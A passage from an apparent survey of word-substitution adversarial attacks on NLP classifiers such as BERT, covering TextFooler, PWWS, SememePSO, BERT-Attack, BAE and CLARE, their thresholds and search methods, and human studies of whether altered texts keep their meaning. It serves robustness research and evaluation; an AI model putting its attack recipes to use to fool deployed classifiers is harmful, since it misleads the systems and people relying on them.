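Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) got less favorable results for TextFooler than the earlier test had. In *BAE*, they asked three annotators to judge successful TextFooler attacks on BERT, using 100 samples from each of three sets of short reviews. The annotators named the right sentiment for 90.3% to 95.7% of the originals but only 79.1% to 83.1% of the altered texts. They also rated each text from 1 (certainly adversarial) to 5 (certainly original), and on one dataset the average fell from 4.26 for the originals to 3.17 for the altered texts. Garg and Ramakrishnan were promoting their own attack, but their test improved on the earlier one by attacking BERT and by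 reporting how people did on the unaltered texts.

Jin and colleagues themselves discuss three kinds of error, one of which comes from words with several senses. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". This type of embedding uses the same list of numbers for "shows" in every sentence, so the word's neighbours include some that fit only the sense in which evidence shows that something is true.

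Other errors are grammatical. In "A man with headphones is biking", the attack replaced "biking" with "motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb.

The remaining errors depend on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" would do no harm in a film review, but it can change the correct answer when the task is to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. If the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, "a kid is running" follows. "A girl is running" does not, because the kid may be a boy, so a model that changes its answer to "neutral" is right.

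Even some of the examples that Jin and colleagues chose to show the benefit of the sentence-encoder check are doubtful. TextFooler changed the end of "like a south of the border melrose place" to "melrose mise" without the check and to "melrose spot" with it. "Melrose spot" is better English, but a reader may miss the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*. In another example, using the check led TextFooler to replace "expressive" with "affective" in a description of computer-animated faces.

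### The settings in the paper and in the code

Jin and colleagues give the word-similarity threshold δ as 0.7. TextAttack's developers set it to 0.5 in their re-implementation of the attack, citing the released code and some empirical results in a comment. Hauser, Meng and colleagues also report 0.5 in *BERT is Robust!* (2021).

A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between two word vectors, and a threshold of 0.5 allows up to 60. The lower threshold admits looser synonyms, which gives the attack more chances to change the model's answer. Anyone who rebuilds TextFooler using the paper's threshold of 0.7 will get a weaker attack than the one behind the published results. In a comparison between attacks, one may also score higher because of a looser filter rather than a better search.

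In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) ran Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack on BERT with SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 17 words. When they loosened the attack's limits on embedding distance and language-model score, its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. However, the share of successful attacks that kept their original label, according to human annotators, fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures shows that the attack both fooled BERT and kept the label for about 49% of all attacked sentences before the change and 47% after it, so the whole gain in success rate came from texts whose label had changed.

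The released code differs from the paper's description in other ways. According to TextAttack, it lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would allow swaps like "motorcycle" for "biking".

The sentence-encoder check also contains a mistake, which has the opposite effect of making the check much stricter. The check uses angular similarity, which should be 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the two sentences' vectors. With a threshold of 0.5, that formula would accept any angle up to 90 degrees, and so nearly any sentence. But TextAttack's developers found that the code leaves out the division by π. It therefore requires 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which limits the angle to 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, and corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.88.

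However, the check covers only a 15-word window around each swap, and it compares the new version with the text just before that swap, not with the original. Several small changes can each pass and still add up to a large one. TextAttack's version skips the check for texts shorter than the window. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, so most would go unchecked.

When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-encoder check, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. They suggest that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in short sentences. A simpler explanation may be that the check had hardly applied to SNLI. The average similarity of altered SNLI sentences to their originals was 0.45 with the check and 0.44 without it.

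### Where other attacks find their words

Five other attacks from the same two years also try replacements until the model's answer changes, but they take their candidates from different sources. The table lists their main settings. The values for BERT-Attack are the ones Hauser and colleagues record.

| Attack | Source of candidate words | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in a synonym-adjusted embedding space | Word similarity at least 0.7 (paper) or 0.5 (code); same part of speech; sentence-encoder check |
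| PWWS | Synonyms in the WordNet dictionary; for names, another name of the same type | No similarity threshold |
| SememePSO | Words with the same units of meaning in the HowNet dictionary | Same part of speech; at most 25% of words changed |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's top 48 predictions, with the original word left visible | Antonyms removed in sentiment tasks; sentence similarity at least 0.2; at most 40% of words changed |
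| BAE | BERT's top 50 predictions for a hidden word or an inserted gap | Same part of speech for replacements; antonyms removed in sentiment tasks; sentence similarity at least 0.8 |
| CLARE | Predictions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, for a gap | Predicted probability at least 0.005; text similarity at least 0.7 |

#### Dictionaries

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word, the attack finds the WordNet synonym that lowers the victim's confidence most, and calls that drop ΔP. It also computes the word's saliency S, the drop in confidence when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. The order of replacement depends on both:

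H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × ΔP(w)

Softmax turns the saliency scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A word therefore comes early in the order if the victim model relies on it and it has a damaging synonym.

On IMDB, PWWS cut an LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0% while changing 3.4% of the words. It was less effective on AG News, where it cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 90.6% to 56.7%. Ren and colleagues did not test it on BERT.

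Words listed as synonyms in a dictionary share at least one sense, but it may not be the sense the writer meant. In one example, PWWS changed "this movie was funny as hell" to "this movie was laughable as hell", and the LSTM's prediction changed from positive to negative. Both words can describe what makes people laugh, but a film critic who writes "laughable" usually means that the film is bad. The rest of the review was still positive, so readers would probably still label it positive.

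The treatment of names is harder to defend. PWWS replaces the name of a place, person or organisation with another of the same type, choosing the most frequent one that never occurs in training texts with the right label. Ren and colleagues regard this as a slight change of meaning, but replacing one country with another changes what a news item is about. The rule also ensures that the model was trained on the new name only with other labels.

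Zang and colleagues' attack, SememePSO, uses HowNet, which describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word may replace another if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gives about 11 candidates per word on SST-2, compared with about three from either WordNet or Alzantot and colleagues' filtered embeddings.

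WordNet has no substitutes for "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", while HowNet has more than 60, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate. These substitutes preserve the label in a sentiment task, but they are not synonyms. HowNet's sememes for these words identify the general category, food, more than the particular food.

The other half of the name refers to particle swarm optimisation, a search method inspired by flocks of birds. The program creates 60 versions of the sentence, called particles, each with one random swap. It then repeats the following steps up to 20 times:

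1. It scores every particle by the victim's confidence in the wrong label, and stops if any of them already gets that label.
2. It records the best version that each particle has reached so far, and the best that any particle has reached.
3. It moves each particle towards these records by copying some of their words. In early rounds it relies more on the particle's own best version, and in later rounds more on the overall best.
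4. It may add a random swap, with probability max(0, 1 − 2E/D), where E is the number of words already changed and D is the length of the sentence. If 5 words out of 20 have changed, the probability is 0.5. Once half have changed, it is zero.

SememePSO succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. The same search with WordNet synonyms succeeded on only 80.9% of SST-2 sentences, so the larger supply of candidates helped.

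Human annotators gave the original label to 72.0% of 200 altered SST-2 sentences, compared with 90.0% of the unaltered ones. The two rival attacks had similar rates, and no difference between the attacks was statistically significant.

#### Language models

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020, a different team from TextBugger's) uses one copy of BERT to suggest words that might fool another copy trained for the task. BERT learned language partly by guessing hidden words from their context, so it can propose words for any position in a sentence. The attack ranks the words much as TextFooler does, then feeds BERT the whole sentence with nothing hidden and takes the most likely predictions at each position, so one pass gives candidates for every word. For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, the attack tries combinations of likely pieces.

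BERT-Attack slightly outperformed TextFooler on long reviews while changing fewer words. It reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% on IMDB by changing 4.4% of the words, and to 5.1% on Yelp by changing 4.1%. It needed 454 queries per IMDB review, less than half as many as TextFooler. On SNLI hypotheses, however, TextFooler lowered accuracy more.

Li and colleagues had three people label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, and took the majority answer. These human labels were 91% accurate on the original IMDB texts and 85% on the altered ones; on MNLI, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. They explain that the two sentences of an MNLI pair share many words, so changing one sentence makes the pair hard to judge. This is one reason the attack suits entailment poorly, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the perturbations do not mislead human judges. In one of their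 examples, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it". They acknowledge that BERT's candidates can be antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, hides a word and then uses BERT to generate replacements. It can also insert a new word next to an existing one. Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the benefit of using context with the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises". TextFooler turned this into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BAE's version is fluent English, though "enough" is fainter praise than "many".

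BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets when it only replaced words, but it became stronger when it could both replace and insert them. On a set of short Yelp sentences, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 95% to 27%, BAE's replacements alone cut it to 31%, and replacements with insertions cut it to 12%.

TextAttack's implementation of BAE raises the sentence-similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.936 to correct for a missing π in code that BAE inherited from TextFooler. It also compares each altered text with the original instead of the previous alteration. Hauser and colleagues got a success rate of only 14% on AG News with this implementation. Later results for "BAE" may therefore describe a stricter attack than the one in the paper.

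CLARE, presented in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one, for instance by cutting "New York" to "York". In each case it creates a gap and fills it using a language model, which *Universal Adversarial Triggers* identifies as RoBERTa. A candidate needs a predicted probability of at least 0.005 and a similarity score of at least 0.7, according to *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022). For each position separately, CLARE chooses the passing candidate that most lowers the victim model's confidence in the right label. It then decides the order in which to apply these changes.

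Inserting and merging words lets CLARE produce a wider range of fluent sentences, but also creates more ways to change the meaning. For example, adding "barely" to "The jokes are funny" keeps the sentence grammatical but reverses the opinion.

### Why a fitting word need not be a synonym

A language model fills a gap with words that people are likely to write there, which may not mean the same as the original word. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "the food was good". If "good" is hidden, BERT may well suggest "bad", because both words fit the grammar and people use both to describe food. "Cold", "free" and "late" would also fit.

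Leaving the original word visible, as BERT-Attack does, helps somewhat. Li and colleagues point out that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", then "dog" fits just as well. When "cat" is visible, BERT's predictions stay closer to it. But a related word may not be a synonym, and BERT's training task never required it to distinguish synonyms from other related words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found less than one true synonym, on average, among BERT's top 30 suggestions by either method.

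Filters remove some unsuitable replacements. A list of antonyms can exclude "bad" as a replacement for "good", but it doesn't exclude "cold", and BERT-Attack and BAE use such a list only for sentiment tasks. The part-of-speech check also accepts "cold", since "cold" and "good" are both adjectives. The only remaining filter is the sentence encoder, which compares two sentences that are identical except for one word.

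The search then increases the share of substitutions that alter the meaning, because it keeps the candidates that change the victim model's answer. Suppose a candidate set contains ten true synonyms and ten words that alter the meaning. If each synonym has a 10% chance of changing the answer and each of the other words has a 50% chance, the expected result is one successful synonym and five successful non-synonyms. Non-synonyms are then half of the candidates but five-sixths of the expected successes. The effect is stronger for more accurate models, since they should ignore synonyms and respond to real changes in meaning.

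Garg and Ramakrishnan noticed that the sentence encoder may even give higher scores to worse texts. When BAE both replaced and inserted words, the encoder rated its altered sentences as more similar to the originals than when BAE only replaced words. But human readers found the texts with insertions less natural and identified their sentiment less accurately.

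## The first surveys and how they sorted attacks, 2019 and 2020

By the end of 2019, researchers had published so many attacks that they were hard to track. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counted 47 papers on adversarial text up to November of that year. Of these, 43 were about attacks, three about testing or verifying models, and one about defence. Several surveys tried to organise this work. They gave researchers common terms for describing how an attack works, but no category for whether the altered text was still a fair test.

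### The scheme of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues drew on papers from seven leading conferences on language processing and AI, and on preprints chosen for their quality, novelty and sometimes citations. None of the seven is a security conference, but the survey includes some security papers, such as TextBugger. It also covers attacks on malware detectors, which do not process language but take discrete inputs too.

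They classify attacks in five ways:

- by access to the model, white-box or black-box;
- by target: an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted one tries to produce a particular wrong answer;
- by granularity, meaning the unit that the attack changes, such as a character, a word or a sentence;
- by application, meaning the victim's task;
- by the type of neural network under attack.

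The scheme sorts attacks first by the attacker's access to the model, then by technique. White-box attacks fall into seven groups, three of them named after attacks on images. Black-box attacks may add, edit, or paraphrase text, generate it with a separate network, work on a substitute for the victim model, or repurpose the victim model for another task. The table shows where five attacks from 2016 to 2018 fit.

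| Attack | Access and technique | Target | Unit | Task | Control on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | White-box, from an image attack | Binary | Word embedding | Text classification | None listed |
| HotFlip | White-box, direction-based | Untargeted | Character | Text classification | None listed |
| AddSent and AddAny | Black-box, added text | Untargeted | Word | Reading comprehension | None listed |
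| TextBugger | Black-box, edits | Untargeted | Character, word | Sentiment | Four distance or similarity measures |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Black-box, edits | Untargeted | Word | Sentiment, entailment | Distance between word vectors |

"Binary" means that the model has only two labels, so causing any wrong answer is the same as causing a specific one. The scheme also shows some practical differences between attacks. HotFlip and TextBugger both misspell words, but someone without access to the model's internals could run only TextBugger's black-box version.

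Only the last column bears on realism, and it is the least reliable. Zhang and colleagues list no control for eight of the 15 black-box attacks in their table, but that does not mean the attacks had no limits. Wang and colleagues list edit distance for DeepWordBug and cosine similarity for HotFlip, while Zhang and colleagues list nothing for either. The column also omits AddSent's use of crowd workers to reject sentences that contradicted the right answer, which was a more direct check than any similarity score.

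The scheme came from research on images. Zhang and colleagues took their account of threat models from a 2017 survey by Yuan and colleagues, which was mainly about images. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, the earliest of the surveys to cover text, drew on the same source for its four criteria: the attacker's knowledge, whether the attack is targeted, the linguistic unit and the task. A scheme for text also has to cover whether the right answer has stayed the same after the attack changes the input. Schemes for images can leave this out because a tight limit on pixel changes largely ensures it.

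The "motivation" in Zhang and colleagues' threat model is the researcher's, either to test a model or to strengthen it. The threat model leaves out what a spammer or a fraudster would want. Zhang and colleagues summarise Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 call for more plausible attackers but do not build it into their scheme.

### Measuring how much a text has changed

Zhang and colleagues sort measures of perturbation into four groups. Norm-based measures apply the distances used for images to embeddings. Grammar measures include grammar checkers and perplexity, a score for how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Measures of meaning compare word vectors by cosine similarity or straight-line distance. Edit-based measures count the changes between the original and altered texts or compare their words.

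One measure in the last group is the Jaccard coefficient:

J = words that appear in both texts / different words in the two texts together

"The museum is now open" and "The museum is not open" share four of their six distinct words, so J is 0.67. "The film is now showing" and "The movie is now showing" also score 0.67, though only the first pair differs in meaning.

Word mover's distance uses embeddings. It measures how far the words of one text would have to travel in the embedding space to become the words of the other:

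distance = smallest possible sum of Tᵢⱼ × ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of a word in the first text and a word in the second, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of the text that moves from one to the other. Words that appear in both texts don't have to move, so if an attack swaps one word in a text of n words, the result is the distance between the old word and the new one, divided by n. The same swap counts ten times as much in a 20-word sentence as in a 200-word review. This scaling is reasonable for sentiment, since one word rarely decides the tone of a long review, but not for a question about the detail that the attack changed.

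The Jaccard coefficient and word mover's distance both ignore word order, so they treat "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" as identical, with a coefficient of 1 and a distance of 0. Wang and colleagues list much the same measures and acknowledge that nobody had established which works best in which situation.

### Visible changes and changed answers

Zhang and colleagues discuss realism among the open problems at the end of their survey. They argue that attacks which produce invalid words or bad syntax would struggle against a real system, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot these errors. They accept noticeable errors only when the aim is to strengthen the model by training it on the altered texts. They also insist that an attack must not change the correct answer, and say that few of the works they reviewed had considered this.

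The evidence does not fully support their first argument. TextBugger had fooled commercial sentiment services, often with visible misspellings, so some real systems evidently did not catch such errors.

Their point about changed answers is stronger. In at least five of the 27 works in the two main tables, the researchers had asked people to label the altered texts or answer questions about them: Jia and Liang's, HotFlip, TextBugger, the genetic attack and Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrases. That is a minority, as Zhang and colleagues say, but readers cannot check this against the tables, which do not show which works had such a test or what the results were.

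*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* notes that readers may label a text correctly and still notice that something is wrong with it. It therefore considers asking people about grammar and similarity to the original more informative than asking them to label the text, and recommends more studies of that kind.

Zhang and colleagues wanted less human involvement, at least in making the attacks. They considered manual work slow and impractical, citing as an example Jia and Liang's attack, whose added text they called "meaningless". The word fits AddAny's strings, but AddSent adds grammatical statements that crowd workers have corrected. Without those workers the attack would be cheaper, but we would have much less reason to trust that the original answer was still right.

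The clearest rule for a fair attack in these surveys comes from machine translation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) describes a 2019 proposal by Michel and colleagues that an altered sentence should keep its original meaning in the source language but lose it in translation. Suppose an attack changes "The soup was good" to "The soup was cold". If the new sentence is translated as "the soup was cold", the system has made no mistake. Wang and colleagues also mention this criterion but are not sure that it improves on the usual measures.

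### Defences

Zhang and colleagues divide defences into adversarial training and distillation. The simplest kind of adversarial training adds altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Another kind adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

J(f(x), y) + λ × J(f(x′), y)

J is the model's error, and λ sets how much the altered text x′ counts relative to the original x. A third kind, robust optimisation, looks for the most damaging alteration in a permitted set S(x) and trains the model to get that one right:

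minimise the average of [the largest error on any x′ in S(x)]

All three use the original label y for the altered text. If the alteration has changed the right answer, training teaches the model the wrong one. So even if visible errors are acceptable in training data, as Zhang and colleagues hold, changed answers are not.

Their example of robust optimisation comes from malware detection, where S(x) contains altered versions of a malicious program that still do what the original did. Researchers can ensure this by restricting the changes they make. For text, S(x) may be a list of supposed synonyms, and nothing similar ensures that each one preserves the meaning. The same problem affects verification, which aims to prove that no permitted change can alter a model's answer. Wang and colleagues describe one method that gives guarantees against word substitutions on IMDB and SNLI. Such a guarantee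 covers only the listed substitutions, including any that should change the answer.

Distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that the first one produces, after a "temperature" T has evened them out:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / sum of exp(zₖ/T) over all labels

The z values are the first network's raw scores. If they are 2 and 0, then T = 1 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, while T = 10 gives 0.55 and 0.45. The second network is meant to react less sharply to small changes in its input. Zhang and colleagues report only one test, on malware detectors, where adversarial training worked better.

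Huq and Pervin thought that Zhang and colleagues had neglected defences, and they described several more. One, the synonym encoding method, gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code before the text reaches the model. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them cannot change the model's answer. But if the clustering also puts "hot" and "cold" together, the model can no longer distinguish them. Huq and Pervin concluded that no defence yet worked against every type of attack.

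### Where the categories differ

All of these surveys distinguish attacks by the unit of text they change. Huq and Pervin add a "multi-level" class for attacks that combine units. The surveys do not always agree on where an attack belongs:

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Huq and Pervin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Character | Character | Multi-level |
| TextBugger | Character and word | Multi-level | Character |
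| AddSent and AddAny | Word | Sentence | Sentence |

Some of the other classifications are odd. Zhang and colleagues list Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrases as word-level, though these can restructure a whole sentence. Huq and Pervin list Michel and colleagues' attack as sentence-level, though they themselves describe it as replacing one word. Wang and colleagues label an example character-level, though its only change is replacing "this" with "that".

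The surveys also disagree about which attacks are targeted. Zhang and colleagues call both HotFlip and the genetic attack untargeted, while Wang and colleagues call both targeted. Each survey mislabels one of the two. By either survey's definitions, HotFlip is untargeted, because it only raises the model's error, and the genetic attack is targeted, because it raises the model's confidence in a chosen wrong label.

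These are mostly quibbles, and the shared terms were useful. A phrase such as "untargeted black-box word-level attack" specifies the attacker's goal, their access to the model and the unit of text they change. Researchers still describe attacks this way.

Knowing which unit an attack changes, however, is not enough to tell whether the right answer stays the same. Replacing "film" with "movie" and replacing "good" with "bad" are both word-level changes. Zhang and colleagues' group of edit-based attacks includes one on dialogue systems that makes some changes that should not affect the reply, such as paraphrasing, and others that should, such as adding a negation. The system fails if its reply changes after a paraphrase or stays the same after a negation.

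Another attack in this group, by Minervini and Riedel, searches for sentences that make an entailment model break a rule of logic. One such rule is that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. As Wang and colleagues explain, the attack scores a violation by subtracting the model's confidence in the second part of the rule from its confidence in the first. If the model is 90% confident that A contradicts B, but only 20% confident that B contradicts A, the score is 0.7. The model must be wrong about at least one of these, whatever the sentences are, so nobody needs to know the right answer. This avoids the problem of changed answers, yet Zhang and colleagues' scheme groups the attack with the genetic attack, as an untargeted black-box attack that edits words.

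### Comparing success rates

Wang and colleagues tried to find which attacks worked best by listing the success rates of attacks tested on the same dataset. For IMDB, they listed 97% for the genetic attack, 93.92% for iAdv-Text, 86.7% for TextBugger, 86.66% for a gradient-based attack by Gong and colleagues, and 67.45% for an attack by Samanta and Mehta.

At least two of these figures are not success rates like the others. iAdv-Text is mainly a training method. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* to improve a classifier by shifting its word embeddings towards those of other real words during training. They report a test error of 6.08% on IMDB, or an accuracy of 93.92%. The survey seems to have mistaken the trained model's accuracy for an attack's success rate.

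The other error is smaller. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) reduced a model's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%. The survey's 67.45% is the share of all reviews the model got wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before. Counting only the reviews it first got right gives (74.53 − 32.55)/74.53, or about 56%.

Even with these corrections, the attacks followed different rules and targeted different models. The genetic attack worked on shortened reviews and only swapped words, while TextBugger could also misspell them. Samanta and Mehta allowed typos that are real words, such as "god" for "good", and words typical of reviews with the opposite label. They reasoned that "hilarious" is praise for a comedy but criticism of a horror film. But adding such words can also easily change a review's correct label.

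Wang and colleagues concluded from their list that white-box attacks generally did better than black-box ones, and that optimisation-based attacks did best, mainly because of their stricter constraints. But stricter constraints would normally lower a success rate, because they leave the attacker fewer options. Without iAdv-Text, the only optimisation-based attack on IMDB that clearly beats TextBugger is the genetic attack, which is black-box.

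They did recognise that a good attack must also produce readable text with the same meaning. To judge this, they looked at one published example from each attack and found synonym swaps less noticeable than misspellings. But one of those examples, from Samanta and Mehta, turns a "plotless comedy" into a "plotless funny" and "a meaningful whole" into "a greatly whole".

Wang and colleagues also submitted published examples from nine papers to ParallelDots, a commercial sentiment service. One that worked was Papernot and colleagues' altered complaint beginning with "Excellent", which the service classified as positive. Most of the others failed, though they give no numbers. Wang and colleagues concluded that attacks on text were not yet practical. But researchers had made these examples to fool other models, so the test shows only that ready-made examples seldom work on a new system. TextBugger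 had done far better against commercial services by querying them directly as it searched for changes.

Wang and colleagues complained that the field had no benchmark or standard toolbox of the kind that image researchers had, and so did Huq and Pervin. A benchmark would let researchers run every attack on the same texts and models. To compare the attacks fairly, they would also have to apply the same constraints to each.

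## Re-testing the attacks under stricter rules, 2020

Researchers had to agree on what the constraints should require and how to check them before they could apply the same constraints to every attack. The first detailed proposal came from machine translation, where changing the input usually changes the correct translation.

### Keeping the meaning in translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed the rule mentioned in the surveys, that an attack should keep the meaning of the source sentence but make the translation lose it, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They point out that without the first requirement, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as a successful attack.

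They turned the rule into a score. Let s be the similarity of the altered source sentence to the original, from 0 to 1, and let d be the relative fall in the quality of the translation:

d = (quality before − quality after) / quality before

If the quality does not fall, d is 0. The attack's success is s + d, and a total above 1 means the translation lost more than the source did. If the source keeps a similarity of 0.9 and the translation's quality falls from 60 to 45, then d is 0.25 and the total is 1.15.

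Michel and colleagues wrote a six-level scale for people to rate how similar two texts are in meaning. At level 3 the key information is the same but the details differ, and at level 4 the meaning is essentially equal but some wording is unnatural. They also looked for an automatic substitute, comparing three scores with human ratings of 900 French and 1,200 English sentence pairs. The best was chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that two texts share. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so it is only a rough guide to similarity of meaning.

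They then attacked several translation models by replacing three words per sentence, under three different rules. These are the results for an LSTM that translates French into English:

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative fall in translation quality | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| One of the ten nearest words in the embedding space | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
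| The same word with letters swapped | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Only the misspellings consistently scored above 1 across languages and models. The comparison favours them somewhat, because a misspelt word shares most of its characters with the original while a perfect synonym may share none. When Michel and colleagues checked this with METEOR, a score that recognises synonyms, the nearest words preserved the source better in Czech and German, but not in French. The nearest words were still often poor synonyms. In one French question, the attack replaced "pourquoi" (why) with "interrogez" (interrogate).

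Michel and colleagues also found that training on altered sentences that no longer match their translations can make a model worse. Training only on sentences with unrestricted replacements lowered the French model's chrF score on ordinary text from 55.7 to 53.4 and made it slightly more vulnerable to misspellings. Training only on misspelt sentences barely changed the score, at 55.6, and cut the damage from misspellings by a third.

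### Six attacks on sentiment models

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked similar questions about sentiment classification. They said a good adversarial example should fool the model, resemble the original text, read naturally and keep the same label. They noted that changing "good" to "tolerable" leaves a sentence looking much the same but can reverse its sentiment.

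They scored the first three criteria automatically but insisted that only people could judge the fourth. One automatic scorer, a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable English, rated jumbled strings of words as very acceptable, so they switched to a score based on the probability a language model assigns to the sentence.

Stronger attacks tend to do more damage to the text, so Xu and colleagues tuned six attacks to lower a model's accuracy by similar amounts before comparing the results. Three that shift word embeddings and pick the nearest real words produced mostly gibberish. HotFlip's word swaps and TextFooler produced better text, but the quality still fell as the attacks grew stronger. On short Yelp reviews, strengthening HotFlip lowered one model's accuracy from 92.5% to 75.3% and the average similarity of the altered texts to the originals from 66.5 to 38.1 out of 100. The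 similarity for TextFooler stayed above 84.

Crowd workers then judged 50 altered reviews for each of the three best attacks at each of two strengths. They said whether each was a good paraphrase, how natural it was and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. TextFooler did best overall, and at the higher strength workers found its texts slightly more natural than real reviews. Xu and colleagues still concluded that all the methods "cheat" to some extent by reversing the sentiment.

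The evidence that TextFooler succeeds by changing a text's true sentiment is weak. Workers agreed with the original sentiment more often when TextFooler and HotFlip were stronger, but they should have agreed less often if the attacks gained their strength by changing the sentiment. Xu and colleagues also gave the altered texts to BERT, and TextFooler's texts fooled it least. They attribute this to TextFooler making only the smallest change needed to push a text past one particular model's boundary between labels. If those changes had reversed the sentiment, BERT should have changed its answer too.

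### A goal and four constraints

In April 2020, three months after Xu and colleagues had ranked TextFooler first, Morris and colleagues published a harsher assessment. They define a successful attack by two conditions. The altered text x′ must achieve a goal G against the model F, and it must satisfy every constraint C that the attacker has chosen:

G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i

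The goal may be to cause a wrong label or, for a translation system, to change every word of the output. The constraints fall into four categories, which Morris and colleagues illustrate with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The grammar stays correct | "Shall I compares thee" |
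| Overlap | Few characters change | "a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

An attacker does not have to meet all four. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone sharing a pirated document can leave obvious changes in it, because the people who download it do not mind.

The overlap category includes chrF, which Michel and colleagues had used as a proxy for similarity in meaning. Morris and colleagues prefer sentence encoders for this because the encoders' scores agree better with human judgments.

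None of the four constraints explicitly requires the label to stay the same, because Morris and colleagues expect the semantics constraint to preserve it. Meaning is usually harder to preserve than the label, so their re-test sets a stricter standard for sentiment attacks than Xu and colleagues' fourth criterion does.

### What judges made of TextFooler and the genetic attack

Morris and colleagues re-tested two attacks that were claimed to preserve meaning and grammar and had high reported success rates. They ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR, and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful adversarial examples and collected ten answers about each from crowd workers.

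The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average rating of at least 4 (agree). TextFooler scored 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack scored 2.70.

Some of TextFooler's substitutions clearly change the meaning of the text. When it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", BERT switched its classification from positive to negative, as most readers would.

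The averages don't show how much the workers disagreed. For a typical text, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer. Morris and colleagues accepted only workers with a good record, but unlike Xu and colleagues, they did not mix in easy test questions to catch careless ones. Random answers would average 3, so they would pull the scores of both good and bad texts towards the middle of the scale.

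LanguageTool, a free grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Among 3,115 pairs of texts, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294, and errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

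The last test was whether people could spot the tampering. Workers saw real MR sentences mixed with ones altered by TextFooler and guessed whether each was "real or computer-altered", making 1,000 judgments on each kind. They were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They wrongly flagged 18.6% of the real sentences and caught 57% of the altered ones, missing the other 43% even though they knew that some of the sentences were fakes. Morris and colleagues did not repeat the test on longer reviews because it would have taken the workers too much time.

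### How the question changes the answer

Jin and colleagues had reported an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for TextFooler's MR sentences, while Morris and colleagues' workers gave its MR sentences 3.37 out of 5 for keeping their meaning. Part of the gap may come from the question, since Jin and colleagues had asked how similar the altered sentence was to the original. Mechanical Turk, where Morris and colleagues hired their workers, offers a ready-made form with much the same wording and a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

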